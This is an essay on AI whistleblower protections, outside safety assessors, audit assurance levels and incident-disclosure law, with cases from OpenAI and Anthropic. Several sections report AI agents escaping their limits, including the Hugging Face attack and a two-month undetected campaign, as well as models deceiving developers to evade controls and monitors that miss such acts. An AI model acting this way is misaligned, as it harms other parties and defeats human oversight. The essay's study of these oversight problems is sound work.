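The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, suppliers and former employees. It covers breaches of EU law that have happened or are very likely to, so it could protect a tester in Dublin who warns about a misleading report before anyone sends it to European regulators. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they have good reason to think that an authority would ignore them or that someone will destroy the evidence.

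In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has applied to such reports since 2 August 2026. Staff in the United States can also send the AI Office information, but it can do little for them if they lose their jobs as a result.

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law on AI, a security weakness, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September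 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it protect reports of a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | No |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and many others | Generally not, though an expected breach can be enough |
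| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly |

The bill's slow progress is surprising. Even industry figures who usually oppose regulation have objected less than one might expect to protecting whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress could also weaken the state laws. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Without those requirements, protected employees would have fewer violations to report.

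Securities law may become more useful to AI workers. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or the authorities. A false claim about a model's safety could amount to such fraud if it would matter to investors.

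An employee who reports only to a manager may not be protected by the Dodd–Frank Act's rules against retaliation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they apply only to people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises staff to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters made up over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier, since internal reporters may also make up over 90% of all whistleblowers.

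### What is known about use

There is almost no public data on whether these channels work. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and finds that none publishes the outcomes of staff reports. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its index zero for measuring the effectiveness of their reporting systems. It notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are relatively open about theirs, so confidentiality does not seem to justify publishing nothing.

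Each year, a developer could publish how many safety concerns it received, how many were about the evidence for a release, how long each took to handle, and how many changed a decision. It could also report what share of the people who raised them still worked there a year later, compared with similar colleagues. A small company might have to combine several years of data so that nobody could identify individual reports.

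Evidence on staff trust is also thin. *Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for published policies, includes interviews with insiders who did not know how their company's channel worked or did not trust it. People who agree to speak to a whistleblower charity are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey of staff at six developers, but do not appear to have published any results. Because they cannot ask respondents for proof of employment, they use questions that only an insider should be able to answer.

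The Future of Life Institute suggests a better test, in which companies ask their own staff whether they can raise safety concerns without fear. It considers 70% agreement good practice. Companies could survey their staff easily because they already know who their employees are. They would need an outside firm to collect the answers, though, because staff who fear their employer will not say so in a survey the employer collects.

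Individual cases are hard to interpret because the company and the employee often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, but said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. Another Google employee said the company had punished her for reporting a manager, but a British tribunal rejected all her claims. None of these disputes is about misleading evidence for a release.

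AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six named and 16 anonymous cases from AI and other large technology companies. One person's reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. The examples are encouraging, but as with Beri and Baker's famous cases, many failed reports are probably missing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

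Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the post). He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

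OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models and was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

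Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the researchers' open letter contains some support for each side. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers had discussed their outside contacts with executives and board members, which makes secret leaking less likely. It also reports that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive. OpenAI has not published its evidence and may have good reasons not to, such as other employees' privacy.

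The law might not help the three even if their account is accurate. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to people at the company who can act on them, but METR is a private organisation, so reports to it may not qualify. Korbak's internal warnings are more likely to qualify, if they concerned a catastrophic danger. He would then have to show that they contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

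Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could silence other staff. Wang wrote that OpenAI's message to remaining employees was that they could be next "without being told why". Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid it, so their safest response is to say less to outside assessors. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have hired an independent lawyer to review the evidence and publish at least a conclusion. OpenAI has not said that the committee did so.

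### Why staff went to the press

Staff were already speaking out before the dismissals. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes the reaction to his resignation and accusation, drawing on accounts from about a dozen employees at several companies. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had merely made their group chat public. According to CoinGape, Axios published an article in November about worries over unreleased models, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

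Many of these people thought their companies were developing AI too quickly, and their executives already knew about this objection. A reporting channel is badly suited to such a disagreement, which does not involve exposing a hidden fact. Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team could correctly find that the right people had made the decision with enough information, and the employee's objection would remain unresolved.

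The employees also wanted several companies to slow down together. No internal channel at Anthropic can influence OpenAI, but publicity can, perhaps partly because AI companies compete for researchers. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Some employees used both publicity and internal pressure. Six people told The Irish Times that workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

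A press report is therefore not always evidence that a company's channel has failed. A better sign of failure would be an employee who gave a journalist proof of a false safety result after reporting it internally, or because they were afraid to report it internally. None of the autumn's articles clearly describes such a case, but that employee would also have the most to lose from being identified, so the details might never be published.

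### Secrets, mistakes and trust

Executives worry that employees will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. An AI model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and details of its weaknesses could help criminals. These risks are a good reason to restrict disclosure to the public, but a much weaker reason to restrict reports to the board or a regulator, who can keep the material confidential. American law already makes this distinction. Since 2016, people have been immune from trade-secret claims if they confidentially give information to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers that aren't illegal.

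The tester can usually report the problem without revealing anything valuable. They can show that a report omits four runs by giving only the run identifiers and results, without the prompts or the model's answers. An investigator with access to the log can look up the rest.

Employees can also be wrong, especially about tests outside their own field. OpenAI and its competitors protect employees who make honest mistakes, but a mistaken accusation can still hurt a colleague. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without disclosing confidential information. An employee could ask, for example, whether it is normal to discard a test run after a certain kind of error, and might learn that there was nothing to report. A company could offer the same service internally. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2026 by letting staff make informal inquiries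 about possible breaches of its scaling policy before deciding whether to report them.

The hardest objection is that a company must be able to trust its safety researchers, because they need access to its most sensitive systems. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". If managers suspect that anything they write may be shared outside the company, they will write less down and invite fewer people to meetings, which would make misleading justifications easier to hide. But the dismissed researchers had almost the same worry, that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. A company can reduce both fears by writing down what its safety staff may share with which outsiders. If it later dismisses someone for breaking that rule, it should tell them in writing what they shared, when, and with whom.

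## Outside assessors, incident reports and laws against false safety claims

The rules for talking to outside assessors are unsettled, partly because few assessors worked inside AI companies until recently. An outside assessor can examine a deployment justification even after the chief executive has approved it, and has no job at the company to lose. But a developer can mislead an assessor by controlling what the assessor sees.

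### What an assessor needs

Suppose the invented company gives an assessor two weeks with its computer-operating model. If the product team chooses the questions, it can pick a test designed for the model to pass, such as whether the version trained to refuse will break into a network. The assessor therefore has to choose the questions, and change them when an early result looks odd.

The assessor also needs raw data, because the team's summary contains one test run and the log contains five. Raw data can confirm that the company tests and sells the same model. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as part of the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers noticed when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads.

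Some facts are never written down, so an assessor can learn them only by talking to people. If 100 people worked on the release and three know about the four failed runs, an assessor who interviews ten at random has a 27% chance of meeting at least one of them. With 30 interviews, the chance is 66%. If managers pick the interviewees, the chance may be zero.

An assessor who finds the missing runs must be free to publish the finding, or at least to tell the board. If the developer can delete findings it dislikes, readers cannot tell whether the assessor found no problems or the developer cut them from the report.

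An assessor's pay should not depend on the result. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a reform that stopped factories from choosing or paying them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although developers give it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still cannot assess models if developers stop inviting it.

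Developers used to grant very little of this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it had the final say on that content. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Testing that late could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development.

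### How much deception an audit can rule out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI assurance levels", which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage used to advise OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
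|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the model's workings, sample logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, broken rules in the areas they examine | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
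| 3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, safety-related messages and all relevant staff | Most concealment and material misrepresentation | Collusion between several parties, sabotaged monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, even about small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

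Starting at level 2, auditors can detect selective reporting because they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they audit is the one in use. At level 2, they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This assumption does little harm if a product lead is misleading executives who want the truth, because the executives can give the auditors whatever they ask for. If the chief executive is behind the deception, the company needs a level 3 or 4 audit.

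Neither is available yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. For level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to provide the money.

Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal, so their case for more audits warrants some caution. But they also concede that the cheapest kind of audit, the kind assessors had already carried out, would not detect intentional concealment, an admission that does not help them sell such audits.

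### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They will look at training, safety tests and use by OpenAI's own staff, and ask whether the model's written reasoning would reveal such attempts.

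METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

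Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives Transluce's staff access to a handful of models, at least one of which is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access.

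OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The right to report refusals is valuable because it lets assessors reveal that a company is withholding information. In Dye's model of disclosure, managers can hide bad news because nobody knows whether they have any. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused to show it a set of test results, readers know the results exist and can draw their own conclusions. They should not assume the worst, since some refusals will protect legitimate secrets.

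Under a rule that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that a report omits four failed runs. Apollo can publish this if it finds the runs in a log. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

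This rule keeps Apollo from publishing one employee's misunderstanding as fact. It also gives OpenAI a reason to check before it answers, because a false attestation would be a specific statement that a regulator could later investigate. But OpenAI may also infer from the request that someone has talked. The American public broadcaster NPR reports that if employees who are not on a pre-approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to come forward on those terms after three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information.

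### Less than the promised access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral critic, but Transluce's announcement confirms several of the restrictions. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

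Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for detecting misleading justifications, because the assessors will study models, tests and monitors, while a false claim of legal clearance or an edited summary would arise between the test and the decision. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results inform release decisions.

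Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as an outside check on OpenAI's claims about them would be a mistake.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

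Companies have good reasons to screen outside assessors who will handle unreleased models. Security is a weaker reason for a company to choose which employees the assessors may interview, because the company has already decided to trust the assessors with those models.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with at least one assessor. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

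Other assessors get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and assessors in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

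### What METR disputed in a Risk Report

METR had already been examining Anthropic under an earlier arrangement. From mid-August to late October, it studied internal data, interviewed employees and compared the public version of the August Risk Report with the private one. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix dangers.

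METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration that was occurring.

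*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

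Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement was true on that measure. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it, so a reader could easily be too confident. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. None of this suggests that anyone meant to deceive, and Anthropic's directors were probably not misled, because the company's policy is to send them the report together with the internal criticism. METR could make the comparison only because it had both versions.

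Readers cannot check METR's reasoning very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, though METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

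That is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods that make research faster, but it does not explain why the public report left out the uncertainty around its estimate. Disclosing that uncertainty would have helped competitors very little.

### Is partial access worth having?

Outside assessors have a reason not to be too critical, because the developer that invites them can stop doing so. The developer can also keep their visits short. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit for two days, then invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

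Even so, partial access makes deception harder. In the earlier example, a product lead gains 10 by misleading the reviewers and loses 40 if exposed, so deception stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25%. If internal checks catch 15% of misleading justifications and an outside assessor independently catches 15%, together they catch about 28%, which is above that threshold. The product lead also has to prepare for unpredictable questions and needs more colleagues to stay quiet.

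The calculation fails if the person doing the misleading also decides what the assessor sees, which a chief executive can do but a product lead usually can't. So partial access probably deters staff more than it deters executives. Partial access can also do harm if outsiders treat a narrow assessment as general approval, as ministers did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt. METR's published lists of what it could and could not discuss reduce that danger, at least for people who read them.

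Assessors would depend less on developers' goodwill if every developer had to hire one. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board is supposed to review compliance by the end of January. However, a company that must have an auditor can still look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that has supervised the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal.

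### What an incident reveals about earlier claims

An assessor looks for errors in a justification before something goes wrong, and an incident can later show whether its claims were true. If a developer told its board that experimental models run in an isolated environment, and agents then break into another company's servers, the board learns that the claim was wrong, even if earlier tests had supported it.

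Incidents can also expose weak tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. This useful correction came from ordinary use by staff, not from the review that had allowed that use.

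A failure does not prove that anyone was dishonest. Suppose a company claims that its monitor stops 95% of harmful actions, and agents attempt 100. The monitor stops 95, and outsiders discover the other five. Every public incident is then one that the monitor missed, even though the claim was correct. To judge the claim, the board also needs a record of the blocked attempts.

This affects how to interpret who discovered the incidents of 2026. According to The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic had learned of agents breaking out of their limits from manual audits and outside researchers, but never from automated detection. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own servers. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded a test's boundaries. Monitors may also have stopped attempts that never became news.

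According to The Next Web, monitoring failed to reveal a two-month campaign on a public website. This case is harder to excuse because a long campaign gives a monitor many chances to notice it. A monitor that catches most harmful actions should detect at least one, unless it misses them all for the same reason.

Anthropic found its own incidents by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. The company deserves some credit for looking, but its records already contained the evidence. A developer could search a random sample of old runs every month instead of waiting for a competitor's incident. For each incident, it could also list the statements in earlier justifications that the incident contradicts, and send the list to the people who approved those justifications.

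### Deadlines for disclosure

Full accounts have tended to come weeks or months after the event. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the technical reports to 26 August. OpenAI adopted its own disclosure framework in September. A company can extend deadlines it sets for itself, so legal deadlines matter more.

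California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

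Reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident. A company whose monitor misses a two-month incident therefore breaks no deadline in that time, and a company that looks less carefully has less to report. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking how long each incident went unnoticed and who found it.

SB 53's definitions leave another gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control more broadly, to include a model evading its developer's controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it fits OpenAI's definition much more easily than SB 53's.

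SB 53 reports are also confidential. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. These may reveal trends, but outsiders will rarely be able to use them to compare an incident with a particular company's earlier claims.

### Laws against false safety claims

SB 53 bans developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

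Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which apply to large developers and reach at most $1 million per violation. That is very little compared with the value of a major release. If a false statement brings a release forward and earns the company $100 million, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, though an investigation and the publicity might. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but no court appears to have penalised a developer under either ban so far.

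The consumer law that California used against OpenAI in November has a lower maximum penalty, $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A court can also order a company to change its practices.

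Consumer law is also broader because it makes no exception for sincere beliefs and covers misleading claims about smaller failures, which SB 53's ban on misstating catastrophic risk does not. A vague promise to take safety seriously is hard to prove false under any law, but SB 53 requires companies to publish specific frameworks and reports that a court can compare with the facts.

New York's act also lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, the limit would be €900 million, enough to matter to an executive considering a misleading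 answer.

These laws all concern what a company says to outsiders, so a product lead who lies to the review body probably does not break them unless the company repeats the lie in public or to a regulator. But SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was reasonable as well as sincere. A chief executive who believed a false test result and published it without asking anyone to compare it with the log would still have to explain why it was reasonable not to check. No court has yet decided how much checking is enough, so a cautious company has a good legal reason to let auditors read the log before it publishes the result.
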